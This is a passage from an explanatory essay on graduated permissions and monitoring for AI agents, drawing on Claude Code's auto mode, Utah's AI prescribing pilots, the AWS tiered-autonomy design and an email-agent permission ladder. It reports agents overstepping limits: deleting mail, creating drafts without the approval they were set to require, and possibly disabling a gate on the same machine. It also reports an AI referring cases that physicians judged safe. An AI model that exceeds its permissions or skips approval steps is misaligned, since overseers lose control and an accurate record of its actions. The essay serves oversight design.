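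Vonk had chosen auto mode himself in June, but in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) he objected that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it. The objection has some force, because a person who switches to auto mode deliberately has at least considered what the agent can reach. But it also applies to the old default. People who had never thought about Manual mode were approving commands they hadn't read, and many presumably believed that this kept them safe.

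Auto mode also changes how much the agent does, and Anthropic promotes it partly as a way to let agents work for longer. If reviewers let through 86.4% of dangerous commands and the classifier lets through 11%, an agent in auto mode can take almost eight times as many actions before the same number of dangerous ones get past. That margin is comfortable for someone who does the same work as before, but less so for someone who now leaves several agents running overnight.

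A shared classifier's mistakes also differ from those of tired human reviewers, who overlook different things on different days. A blind spot in the classifier affects every user, so an attacker who discovers it can use it against all of them. The vendor can fix it for everyone at once, as Anthropic did after Apollo Research's attacks, but only after somebody notices it.

The new default is probably right for most programmers, given how they were using the old one. The evidence doesn't yet support the same confidence for email, money or calendars. In those areas, a user can rely on automatic review for routine actions and keep a few decisions for herself. In Claude Code, an explicit "ask" rule still produces a request in auto mode. A similar rule for mail to clients would leave an email user with perhaps five requests a day instead of fifty, and she is much more likely to read five. She can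 also write down what the agent may do, such as replying to colleagues about meeting times and to nobody else, because the classifier can hardly enforce a limit she hasn't stated.

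## Utah's AI prescribing pilots, where review loosens by patient count

A company that wants its AI to prescribe medicine in Utah has to ask the state first, whereas Anthropic could decide for itself when its agent no longer needed a person's approval for each action. In two of Utah's pilots, a doctor approves every prescription at first, and review becomes lighter as the AI treats more patients.

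Nolla Health began a one-year pilot on 5 October 2026. Its AI writes first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne and can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the AI issues prescriptions itself and physicians review them afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

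KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the process for a patient. She pays a $4.99 subscription, answers questions about her health and uploads photos of her face in different lighting. The AI analyses the photos and recommends a treatment, and she then has weekly check-ins. A clinician takes over if she doesn't improve or needs something other than a cream or gel. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that severe and complex cases also go to a doctor.

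On the permission ladder, Nolla's AI starts in confirm-each mode and acts unattended from the 101st patient. After the 500th, doctors read much less of its work, but its permissions stay the same.

### Two sets of thresholds

A second company, Doctronic, has run a pilot since around the start of 2026 in which an AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label or bottle. The AI looks up her latest prescription, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), which both sides signed in October 2025, sets out the pilot's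 stages.

| | Nolla (new acne prescriptions) | Doctronic (renewals) |
|---|---|---|
| A physician approves each decision first | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| A physician reviews each decision afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients |
| Physicians then review | A weekly sample | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Upper bound after a clean first stage | 3.0% | 1.2% |
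| Upper bound after two clean stages | 0.6% | 0.24% |

The bounds use the same formula as the one for the 20 clean drafts, with one decision per patient. They assume that the physicians find no errors and would have noticed any that occurred.

Nolla's first threshold is low for an AI that diagnoses from photographs. If the AI gets 2% of prescriptions wrong, it has a 13% chance of making no errors in its first 100 patients. Physicians would then find about eight wrong prescriptions among the next 400, after they had been issued. That may be tolerable for acne creams, since most mistakes would mean irritated skin or a treatment that doesn't work, but it would be much harder to defend for heart medicines.

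Fadul, Nolla's chief medical advisor, told KSL that the company had also tested the AI on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and called the pilot "just a chance to do it live". Those cases could justify more initial confidence in the AI, but only if people know how many it got wrong and how closely the test photos resemble the ones patients take at home.

Doctronic's thresholds are higher, but its list of about 190 drugs covers a much wider range of potential harm and includes both vitamin D and the blood thinner apixaban. If ten of the first 250 patients need a blood thinner and all ten renewals are fine, the failure rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 26%. Counting each class of drug separately would prevent vitamin renewals from counting toward looser review of blood thinners. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported a separate threshold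 of 250 prescriptions for each class, but the signed agreement counts 250 patients across all classes.

Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says many patients return almost immediately for a second or third renewal. Renewals for the same patient are correlated, so counting patients is more cautious than counting prescriptions.

### What counts as passing

Neither 100 nor 250 is a performance standard. The Doctronic agreement lists things to measure in the first stage, but sets no minimum for any of them: how often the AI approves a renewal, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. It also doesn't require anyone to approve the move to the next stage, so on a literal reading the move happens at the 251st patient.

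The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which the AI must demonstrate "consistent safety" in the first phase before the second begins. The document doesn't define "consistent safety". In practice, the state's AI policy office judges the results, mostly from monthly reports that Doctronic writes.

Without a pass mark, the bounds in the table may never apply. Suppose Nolla's doctors accept 97% agreement as good enough. With three errors in 100 cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as 7.6%, and with 15 in 500, it could be as high as 4.6%. The additional 400 patients make the estimate more precise but don't bring the upper bound close to 0.6%.

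The 97% in the example is also Doctronic's headline result. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

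The second review could raise the figure but not lower it, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician had approved. But a request for more information doesn't prove an error, so 9% probably overstates the failure rate. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent review.

The low severity of the disagreements is reassuring. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians on a published risk scale, and none was worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". However, an outside security test found possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase.

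The AI was also sometimes too cautious. It referred 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians called 31% of those referrals "overly cautious". Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. If tuning added exactly those cases to the AI's approvals, they would make up about one in nine of its renewals. Physicians considered these cases safe to renew, which is some evidence for the change. But a more permissive AI may also approve cases that it was right to refer, and reviewers can't tell how often from records made before the change.

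### Moving back to stricter review

The Doctronic agreement has no rule, such as an error limit, for returning the AI from a later phase to an earlier one. The state could still order a return to prior approval, because the office's director can change the safety protocol in writing. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the state can ask for fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement ends if the plan isn't good enough. Either side can also end it at any time for any reason.

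Nolla's contract gives the state less power to act alone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties, including Nolla, to sign any change to the safety protocol. Unless the protocol already provides for a return to stricter review, the state would need Nolla's consent to add one during the year.

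Cancelling a pilot is a drastic response to a few bad prescriptions, and officials may hesitate to do it while patients rely on the service. A rule agreed beforehand, such as "two wrong prescriptions in a month bring back prior approval", would be easier to use.

### How many errors a weekly sample finds

Once physicians review only a sample of prescriptions, they don't see most of the errors. If a share *p* of decisions is wrong, a random weekly sample of *n* contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Dividing 1 by that probability gives the average number of weeks until a sample includes an error. For Nolla, *n* might be 10 or 30 prescriptions.

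| Share of decisions that are wrong | Sample of 10 finds an error in a given week | Average wait | Sample of 30 finds an error in a given week | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 20.5 weeks | 14.0% | 7.2 weeks |
| 2% | 18.3% | 5.5 weeks | 45.5% | 2.2 weeks |
| 10% | 65.1% | 1.5 weeks | 95.8% | 1.0 weeks |

Some waits will be much longer than average. At a 2% error rate, a weekly sample of ten takes 15 weeks to reach a 95% chance of including at least one error, and a weekly sample of 30 takes five. If the reviewer notices only half of the errors in the sample, the average wait to find one grows to 10.5 weeks with a sample of ten and 3.8 weeks with a sample of 30.

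The harm done before doctors find an error depends on how many patients the AI treats. If it treats 500 a week with a 2% error rate, ten patients a week get a wrong prescription. By the end of the week when doctors find the first error, about 55 patients have received a wrong prescription if doctors sample ten cases a week, and about 22 if they sample 30.

Doctronic samples a percentage of renewals rather than a fixed number. Each wrong renewal has a 5% to 10% chance of being in the sample, so the first one a physician sees is, on average, between the 10th and the 20th. That average doesn't depend on the error rate or the company's size. A fixed sample covers a smaller share of patients as a company grows. If Nolla treated 5,000 patients a week and still sampled 30, the first wrong prescription a doctor saw would be, on average, about the 167th.

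For estimating the error rate, though, the number of cases reviewed matters more than the percentage. Weekly samples of 30 clean cases would take 17 weeks to match the evidence from 500 clean cases. Samples of ten would take 50 weeks, by which time the pilot would be almost over.

Finding one error doesn't show that the AI has become unsafe, since even a good AI eventually makes a mistake. Suppose doctors sample 30 cases a week, and two errors within four weeks restore full review. An AI that is wrong 2% of the time has a 69% chance of triggering the rule in any four weeks, compared with 12% for one that is wrong 0.5% of the time. Doctors should still check similar cases outside the sample after a single error, because the same cause may have affected other patients.

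### When review comes too late

Prior approval can stop a wrong prescription, but later review can only shorten how long the patient takes it. If a physician finds the next day that an acne prescription was for the wrong cream, the patient has probably used it once or not at all. Once the patient stops, her skin recovers except in rare cases, such as a severe allergic reaction.

The same delay may be too long for a renewed blood thinner if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer. The physician can stop the drug but can't undo a bleed that has already happened. A later review is therefore a reasonable substitute for approval only if the harm builds up slowly or is easy to repair, and if the review happens before much of it has built up.

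Doctronic's third phase sometimes fails the second condition. Physicians will review a monthly sample of at most a tenth of renewals. Some renewals last only 30 days, so even a patient whose case is reviewed may have taken the whole supply by then. Sampling protects future patients by revealing problems with the AI, but it does very little for the patient whose prescription was wrong.

Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will switch to reviewing a 10% sample as early as the second phase. But the agreement requires physicians to review every decision for that phase's 1,000 patients, and the state describes the phase as review soon after each prescription. With full review, a doctor would catch each noticeable error after the prescription is issued, possibly in time to prevent harm. A 10% sample would leave nine out of ten patients with a wrong renewal without that protection.

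Acne treatment often takes weeks to work, but 100 patients could sign up in a few days, so the first stage may end before anyone knows whether those patients got better. Faster review wouldn't solve this, because physicians can judge whether a prescription looks right at the time, but only the weekly check-ins can show whether the treatment worked.

### Physicians' objections

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter objecting to the Doctronic pilot. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The Utah Department of Commerce refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good answer for the first phase, but the board also worried about renewals without a physician, which the later phases are meant to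 allow. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group, and board members helped plan Nolla's pilot.

The American College of Physicians (ACP) argues more convincingly that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse, and that agreement between the AI and physicians doesn't by itself show that the AI is safe to use alone. Doctronic's published results have this weakness because the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI had failed to ask about a new symptom, they might have agreed with it and been wrong too.

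Pharmacists raise a related point in Drug Topics (2026): the AI can't measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but a pharmacist can. Doctronic replies in its proposal that clinicians often renew such prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) similarly addresses whether the AI should need a patient's health records by comparing the AI's information with what clinicians usually have when they renew a drug. The comparison is fair if a clinician would have renewed the prescription after only a quick look, but less fair to a patient whose own doctor would have insisted on seeing her.

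Doctronic also bases its case on patients who currently go without their medicine. Pavelle attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to people not taking their medicine, and about 30% of the problem to the difficulty of getting prescriptions. Those are the company's figures for the whole country, but the company is right that a late renewal can also harm a patient. A trial that counts only wrong approvals won't detect that harm. After three months, the state had no robust evidence of benefits and had left most measurements of them for later phases.

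Some critics accept the idea of AI prescribing but, Sunil reports, want the systems to meet entry standards as rigorous as those for doctors. One of them, Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. Utah responds that it is using the pilots to find out whether the systems are good enough. Its agreements run for 12 months, and in each the state declines to endorse the product. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarises a commentary by Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, who counts the staged physician review among the pilot's meaningful safeguards.

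The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it, but Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't decided whether the company behind an AI takes on the same responsibility. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. Nolla's later agreement goes further and forbids the company to use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm.

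### What an email user can copy

An email user can follow the same three stages. She approves the agent's first 100 routine replies before they go out. The agent sends the next 400 without approval, and she reads each one the same evening. After that, she reads a random sample of ten each week. At ten replies a day, the first stage takes ten days and the second takes 40.

The third stage saves her less time than it saves a clinic, because reading all ten of a day's replies takes her only a little over three minutes. The agent sends 70 replies a week, so if she samples ten of them, the first bad reply she finds will on average be the seventh bad one it has sent. She may well prefer to stay in the second stage, at least until the agent sends much more mail.

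She can review mail after it goes out if a second message the same evening would correct a mistake in it, such as a wrong meeting time. She should keep approving contracts before they go out.

Nolla's short list of treatments is probably the easiest part to copy. She could write eight standard replies and have software check that the agent sends only those, filling in only a time and a name. The agent could still pick the wrong reply, but it couldn't invent a discount or promise a delivery date. Each reply would also come up often enough for her to learn how well the agent uses it.

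She has far fewer cases than a company does. If she writes to clients twice a week, 100 approvals will take almost a year, and a new model will probably be released before she finishes. Her 100 cases might also come from the same five clients, while Nolla's come from 100 different people.

She doesn't need an expert to review how the agent handles ordinary mail, because nobody knows better than she does what she has promised and to whom. She would need one if the agent prepared her tax return or moved her savings, because she might approve 100 entries without being able to recognise a wrong one. A clean record would then be very weak evidence that the agent is accurate. Paying an accountant to check ten of the entries would give her better evidence.

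She also has no outside authority that can refuse to promote the agent. She sets the pass mark, counts the errors and benefits from the time saved, so she is likely to forgive a borderline result. Before the trial, she can write down how many errors she will accept and which mistake would end it, then give the note to a colleague who must agree before the agent gets more access. The colleague should also see some of the agent's mail, or he will have to rely on her account of it, much as Utah relied on Doctronic's monthly reports.

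## Building promotion and demotion into products

To copy Utah's method, an email user has to log her agent's mistakes, draw random samples, and remember which model earned which permission. Few people will keep that up by hand. A product could do most of it for her because it already handles every draft, correction and approval.

### Amazon's design for earned permissions

In 2026, Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, published *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design for companies whose agents do jobs like processing refunds. In this design, agents gain permissions by performing reliably over time and lose them when their performance drops.

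The software scores each agent from 0 to 100 on its last 50 actions, and the score determines the agent's tier. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance make up 20% each, and efficiency makes up 15%. Consistency means that the agent uses its tools in a predictable pattern, and compliance includes whether it reasons before it acts.

| Tier | Score | What the agent may do | Closest rung |
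|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0–40 | Read and list | Read-only |
| T2 | 41–70 | Also write, but a person approves high-risk actions | Confirm-each for high-risk actions |
| T3 | 71–90 | Execute and modify, while the software flags anomalies | Unattended |
| T4 | 91–100 | Everything, with audits afterwards | Unattended |

Every agent starts at T1, however well it did in tests. To move up, it must keep its score at least five points above the bottom of the next tier throughout a window of 50 actions. This margin stops an agent near a boundary from switching back and forth between tiers. An agent is demoted immediately if its safety score falls below a separate minimum or the software detects a prompt injection.

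Amazon's DynamoDB database holds the agent's current tier and its history. A gateway between the agent and its tools enforces that tier's limits by checking each call against rules kept outside the agent. A rule that forbids an action overrides any that allow it. The gateway also hides forbidden tools, so the agent is unlikely to try them. In an emergency, an operator can block every tool call with one rule, typically within seconds.

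The gateway is the best part of the design because an agent can't get past it by forgetting a rule. Summer Yue's inbox agent apparently deleted mail because it had lost her instruction.

The scoring is much less convincing. If accuracy is the share of actions the agent gets right, and mistakes don't lower the other four measures, the agent could get seven of 50 actions wrong and still score 96.5, enough to enter the top tier. Its true failure rate could then be as high as 25%. Even after 50 actions with no mistakes, the true rate could be up to 5.8%, which is high for an agent with full access.

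Each agent also has only one score, so fifty correct lookups could help it earn the right to delete accounts, though they are no evidence of how well it handles deletion. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) propose a permission ceiling that the user fixes when she grants access. Good performance can widen the agent's permissions within that ceiling but never raise the ceiling itself. They point out that test results and histories often come from the same session that would be promoted, so an attacker who controls the agent may be able to influence that evidence.

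AWS's system also checks agents after promotion. It mixes a few artificial cases with known correct behaviour into the agent's work and compares the tools the agent calls with the expected ones. This can reveal a decline even when nobody is reading the agent's output. New versions must pass tests that include planted instructions, and one unauthorised tool call in those tests blocks the release.

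The design doesn't test the operators. If they reject 30% of an agent's proposed actions, its safety score can't exceed 70, but if they approve everything without reading it, the limit stays at 100.

AWS reports no results, such as how many agents have been promoted, how often the system has demoted one, or whether companies that use it have fewer incidents. It offers the weights and tier limits as a starting template without deriving them. AWS also sells the system's main components.

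### Research proposals and commercial agents

In July 2026, Michael and Roesner compared permission designs more widely, reviewing 21 research proposals alongside the five commercial agents they had tried.

| Feature | Research proposals | Commercial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Little effort for the user | 12 of 21 | Mainly where an AI model reviews actions |
| Rules in a precise, formal language | 11 of 21 | Almost absent |
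| Enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgment | 12 of 21 | Mostly by asking the user |
| A clear way to change or revoke permissions later | 6 of 21 | Common, with serious gaps |

Of the 12 proposals that reduce effort, six let people write rules in ordinary language. Five predict the rules from context, such as the user's request, and one learns from a limited set of her past decisions. None of the 21 proposals combines low effort with formal rules and dependable enforcement.

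Researchers have paid little attention to taking permissions back. Of the six proposals that clearly allow changes, two allow them only between sessions. Another two update their rules from the user's approvals but don't let her prevent or reverse those updates. A single careless approval could therefore affect later decisions indefinitely.

Commercial agents were better at letting users change their minds, but not reliably. Once Claude Cowork had permission to read or delete files in a folder, the user couldn't revoke it within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions in the history still had it when she reopened them. Codex let users turn automatic review on or off, but only for all tools in a session at once. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no permission settings for its remote browser, where it opened Gmail without asking.

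Claude created email drafts without asking even when set to "Needs approval," which was a transparency problem. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. No other setting made Claude ask about every draft. The products may have changed since then. But if an agent sometimes skips the approval step without telling the user, her record of approved actions is incomplete, and she can't know which actions are missing.

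### Autonomy certificates

Users can't easily test whether a setting works as labeled, so *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the Knight essay that defined the five user roles, proposes that a third party do it. A government agency, non-profit or company would issue an autonomy certificate stating the highest of the five levels at which an agent can operate.

The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent never exceeds the claimed level. The certifier would then run its own private tests. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. If any of these changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate, though minor updates could go through a faster process.

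The essay also sketches a way to measure an agent's level of autonomy. The evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without user help. If it doesn't succeed often enough, she gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on. The least user involvement the agent needs to reach the required success rate determines its level. This procedure partly measures competence, which the essay otherwise separates from autonomy. A poor agent that never asks for anything could get a low autonomy rating because it needs so much help.

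A certificate could well have exposed Claude's unrequested drafts. But it covers how much an agent acts without the user, not how well it acts, so the email user would still need her own trial to find out how often the agent gets a date wrong.

### A ladder for one email agent

The email user gets 50 messages a day. Her agent labels all of them, archives 30, replies to 10 from known contacts, and writes one message to a stranger or about money. A single permission setting for all four jobs would either make her approve every label, which is tedious, or let the agent write to strangers and about money without her approval, which is dangerous.

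She based the numbers in her ladder on the cost of a check and the cost of a mistake. She values her time at $30 an hour. In Yan's experiment, people who approved all 18 actions one by one took 142 seconds, or about eight seconds per action, so checking a label or an archived message costs her about 7 cents. Checking a reply takes her 20 seconds (17 cents), and checking a message to a stranger or about money takes a minute (50 cents).

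A wrong label costs her 50 cents, the value of a minute spent searching. A wrongly archived message usually costs her about $1, but one in 100 contains a deadline that costs $100 to miss, so the average is about $2. As before, a bad routine reply costs $5, and a bad message about money costs $2,000.

| Action class | Cost of a check | Loss from a mistake | Break-even failure rate | Trial length, with one failure allowed |
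|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 6.7 cents | $0.50 | 13.3% | 34 |
| Archiving | 6.7 cents | $2 | 3.3% | 141 |
| Replying to known contacts | 16.7 cents | $5 | 3.3% | 141 |
| Strangers or money | 50 cents | $2,000 | 0.025% | about 19,000 |

Each trial has a fixed length, set so that an agent that makes mistakes at the break-even rate (the cost of a check divided by the loss from a mistake) has at most a 5% chance of passing. A reply takes two and a half times as long to check as an archiving decision, and a mistake in it causes two and a half times the loss, so the two tasks have the same break-even rate and need equally long trials.

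The full ladder looks like this:

| | Labelling | Archiving | Replying to known contacts | Strangers or money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting rung** | Confirm-each | Confirm-each | Draft-only | Draft-only |
| **Evidence for promotion** | At most 1 wrong in 34 | At most 1 wrong in 141 | 20 clean drafts for confirm-each, then at most 1 wrong in 141 for unattended | 20 clean drafts for confirm-each |
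| **What counts as failure** | A label she would change | A message she still had to act on | A wrong fact, date, recipient or promise, including any she corrected | The same, or a wrong amount or account |
| **Trigger for demotion** | 2 wrong in a check of 20 | 2 wrong in a check of 30, or one missed deadline | 2 wrong in a check of 30, or one wrong recipient or promise | One wrong recipient, amount or promise |
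| **Expiry** | After 375 actions or a new model | After 375 actions or a new model | After 150 replies or a new model | Each approval covers one message |
| **Unattended action ever allowed?** | Yes | Yes, but never deletion | Yes, to a fixed list of people | No |

The agent needs only 20 clean drafts to move from draft-only to confirm-each, a number not calculated from the costs. She still reads every message, so the agent gains little freedom as long as the approval request shows her the whole text and all recipients. Zhang and Zhang say that moving from drafting to sending can make an earlier permission out of date, and the 141 replies in the second trial also test the agent on sending. The software counts only one reply per thread to limit correlation between replies.

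The expiry limits are based on the same costs. At the break-even failure rate, each unchecked action loses her, on average, as much as checking it would have cost. If she accepts an average loss of $25 per permission, each one can cover 375 labels, 375 archived messages or 150 replies before it expires. The labelling permission then lasts about a week and the reply permission 15 days. Before renewing a permission, she checks a random sample of 20 labels, 30 archived messages or 30 replies.

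These checks catch a serious decline but not a small one. If the agent starts getting 10% of replies wrong, a sample of 30 has an 82% chance of containing the two mistakes that trigger demotion. At the break-even rate of 3.3%, the chance is only 26%. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 4% chance of losing its permission through bad luck.

No realistic trial could justify letting an agent send messages to strangers or about money unattended. The trial would need 19,000 messages, which would take 52 years at one a day. Even if nine out of ten mistakes cost only $5, it would need about 1,900 messages, or more than five years. Strangers can also plant instructions in their mail, and a run of ordinary messages handled without mistakes doesn't test whether the agent would follow them.

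*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly separates standing permissions for routine tasks that are low-stakes and easy to reverse from permissions that adapt to the risk in high-stakes work.

The ladder is worth the trouble for this user because it cuts her checking time from 15 minutes a day to an average of less than two and a half once the first three classes are unattended. She then checks only the samples and the one sensitive message.

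The software also has to sort actions into the right classes. It can check an address against a list, but a reply to a known contact may still be about money. A language model could pick out the replies about money, but models also make classification mistakes. When Yan had a model classify tools by their descriptions, its errors would have let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

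A cruder filter is safer here. It puts any reply with an amount of money, an account number, an attachment or a word such as "invoice" into the strictest class. The gate in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* likewise applies the most severe class when an action matches several. With this filter, the user will have to approve some harmless messages, such as one that mentions the price of lunch.

### A record that includes corrections

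The product needs a separate record for each action class, covering the user's edits, rejections and unanswered requests as well as approvals. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting its time window or target. Her approval rate is 100%, yet the agent would make the same mistakes without her. The book also distinguishes correcting punctuation from changing the target. For email, the software could make a similar distinction by asking the user whether they would have regretted sending the original.

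The user must be able to record a failure long after the agent acted. *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026) cites a public list of 59 agent incidents, half of which took at least 70 days to come to light. A client may mention a wrong date in a reply weeks after the agent sent it. When the user marks that reply as a failure, the software should recalculate the agent's record, even if the agent has already been promoted.

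The agent must not be able to edit the record or switch off the controls. The system in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* has a ledger that reveals tampering with past entries, but its gate runs on the same computer as the agent. The paper acknowledges that an agent that can run commands there could change the configuration and disable the gate. For email, the vendor can avoid this by running the controls on a server that the agent can reach only through the mail tools. Gmail's permissions don't separate drafting from sending, so the controls also have to enforce draft-only mode.

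### Time to undo

Yan suggests letting the user cancel a reversible action during a short countdown beforehand, or undo it afterwards. Archiving is easy to undo if the product keeps a daily list of archived items with a restore button. To let the user cancel an email, the product has to delay sending it.

A delay helps only if she looks at the outbox. Suppose the software holds replies for an hour and she stops one in five of the bad ones. The average loss from a bad reply then falls from $5 to $4, the break-even rate rises to 4.2%, and the trial shortens from 141 replies to 112. If she never looks, the trial should stay at 141 replies. The product can measure how much the delay helps by counting how many known mistakes she stopped in time.

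Salerno and colleagues also recommend that permission requests show whether an action is recoverable. That would help users decide which requests to check more closely.

### Planted errors for the reviewer

Airports have long tested baggage screeners with fake images of weapons. Security software inserts them into the X-rays of 1% to 4% of bags and records whether the screener notices. The screener then finds out immediately whether the image was a test. If it was, the screener has to look at the bag again without the fake weapon.

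Email software could do the same by changing a date or recipient in a draft. The software must never send the altered draft. If the user approved it, the software would show her the change and return the original for review.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of such tests at a European airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million planted images. Screeners who caught more of the images were also better at catching real prohibited items that people tried to smuggle past them. It took about 100 images per person to get fairly reliable scores, with 70% of the variation reflecting real differences between screeners.

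If the software altered one reply in 20, the email user would get one altered reply every two days and need 200 days to see 100 altered replies. Her trial of 141 replies would include about seven. Even if she caught all seven, she could still be missing up to 35% of mistakes, which would raise a 3.3% bound on the agent's failure rate to 5.1%. Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90%. Promotion may still be reasonable, because reviews that miss a third of the mistakes also prevent fewer losses.

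A user's own confidence is a poor substitute for checking the agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes without visible signs. When they missed these mistakes, they were often still highly confident.

Planted errors can also improve attention. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only one display in ten. The students found more of the Ts when the researchers added extra displays that contained a T much more often. In a second experiment with two possible targets, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. An email product should therefore plant wrong recipients and amounts as well as wrong dates, because practice at spotting wrong dates may not help people spot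 the other errors.

The tests are most valuable for messages to strangers or about money, because the user will keep approving those for as long as she has the agent, and her reading them is the main safeguard.

### A bound in place of a streak

"60 approvals in a row" sounds reassuring but gives the user very little information. After the trial for replies, a better summary would be "One of the 141 replies checked was wrong. Up to 3.3% may be wrong, or about five of the next 150." The summary should also include how many of the planted errors the user caught.

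If the product updates the agent's observed failure rate after every reply, the user may promote the agent the first time the rate looks good. The software can hide the rate until the trial is over, or use a sequential test, which is designed for checking results as they arrive. If a 3.3% failure rate is unacceptable and 0.5% is good, the agent needs 104 clean replies to pass that test, plus about 66 more for each failure.

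The product shouldn't offer to give the agent more access based on how many times she has clicked "Allow" either. A pop-up that offers unattended mode after the tenth approval is likely to appear when she is most tired of approving.

### Expiry after a new model

The record describes one model with one set of instructions and tools. In Zhang and Zhang's scheme, each grant of permission lists the kinds of change that leave it in force, and any other change suspends it before the agent's next action. The email user's permissions would be suspended by a new model or an added payment tool, but not by a new colour scheme.

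A strict rule makes a lot of work for the user if models change often. If the vendor replaced the model every month, she would have to repeat the 20 drafts and 141 approvals each time, which is more than half of her 300 monthly replies. The agent would be much less useful to her, and she would soon look for a way to turn the rule off.

The software could reduce this work by running the new model on the emails from the last trial without sending anything. It would then show her only the drafts that differ from the ones she approved in their recipients, dates, amounts or promises. If 15 differed, she could check them in five minutes. The comparison would not cover new kinds of mail, so a short period in confirm-each mode should follow.

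### Revocation with one tap

A revoke button has to cancel the agent's access at Gmail, stop any running jobs, empty the delayed outbox and end old sessions that still hold permissions, not just send the agent a message. The user also needs a separate revoke button for each class of action, or she will hesitate to stop bad replies because that would also stop the labelling.

Vogel describes a tester of the assistant Instinct who received a summary of her inbox hours after disconnecting her account. The assistant may have read the mail before then, but she couldn't tell. A good product would confirm when access ended and list the data it still holds. Vogel wants independent testers to check that assistants disconnect fully, and to keep checking because models change constantly.

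### Users who neglect their settings

Yan's experiment is the best evidence that people won't maintain a permission ladder. She had 35 participants set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, and 16 of them chose it for all four, so they settled few decisions in advance. They blocked about 40% of the actions that went beyond their instructions, while people who approved every action individually blocked about 60%. They also didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting the rules.

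Reading private information was the clearest case, because the task never required it. "Never" would have been the right rule, but only ten of the 35 chose it. The other 25 made an understandable choice, since they couldn't know in advance what the task would require. A user setting up an email agent on her first day knows just as little about what it will ask for.

This objection is serious for a page full of settings, but less so for a ladder with sensible defaults. The email user would have to correct mistakes, authorise promotions, and check a sample before a permission expires. The software would do the counting and could also suggest narrow rules, as Yan recommends, such as allowing replies to one colleague while still asking about new recipients.

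If she neglects even that, the permission expires and the agent goes back to asking. She loses time, but the agent doesn't keep a permission that nobody is checking. She might tap "renew" without looking, so the software should renew the permission only after she has opened the sampled messages, some of which contain planted errors. Some users will find this so annoying that they switch to a product without it.

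### Vendors and fast promotion

A vendor has good reasons to promote agents quickly. An agent that rarely interrupts makes a better impression, and a vendor that charges by usage earns more when the agent works without waiting. Customer feedback may also encourage quick promotion. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) with 199 participants, in which some interfaces made people think before accepting an AI's answer. People liked the most effective interfaces least. Yan's participants felt equally in control under all three designs, although one protected them less. A vendor that relies on satisfaction scores could therefore get better ratings after removing its most effective safeguards.

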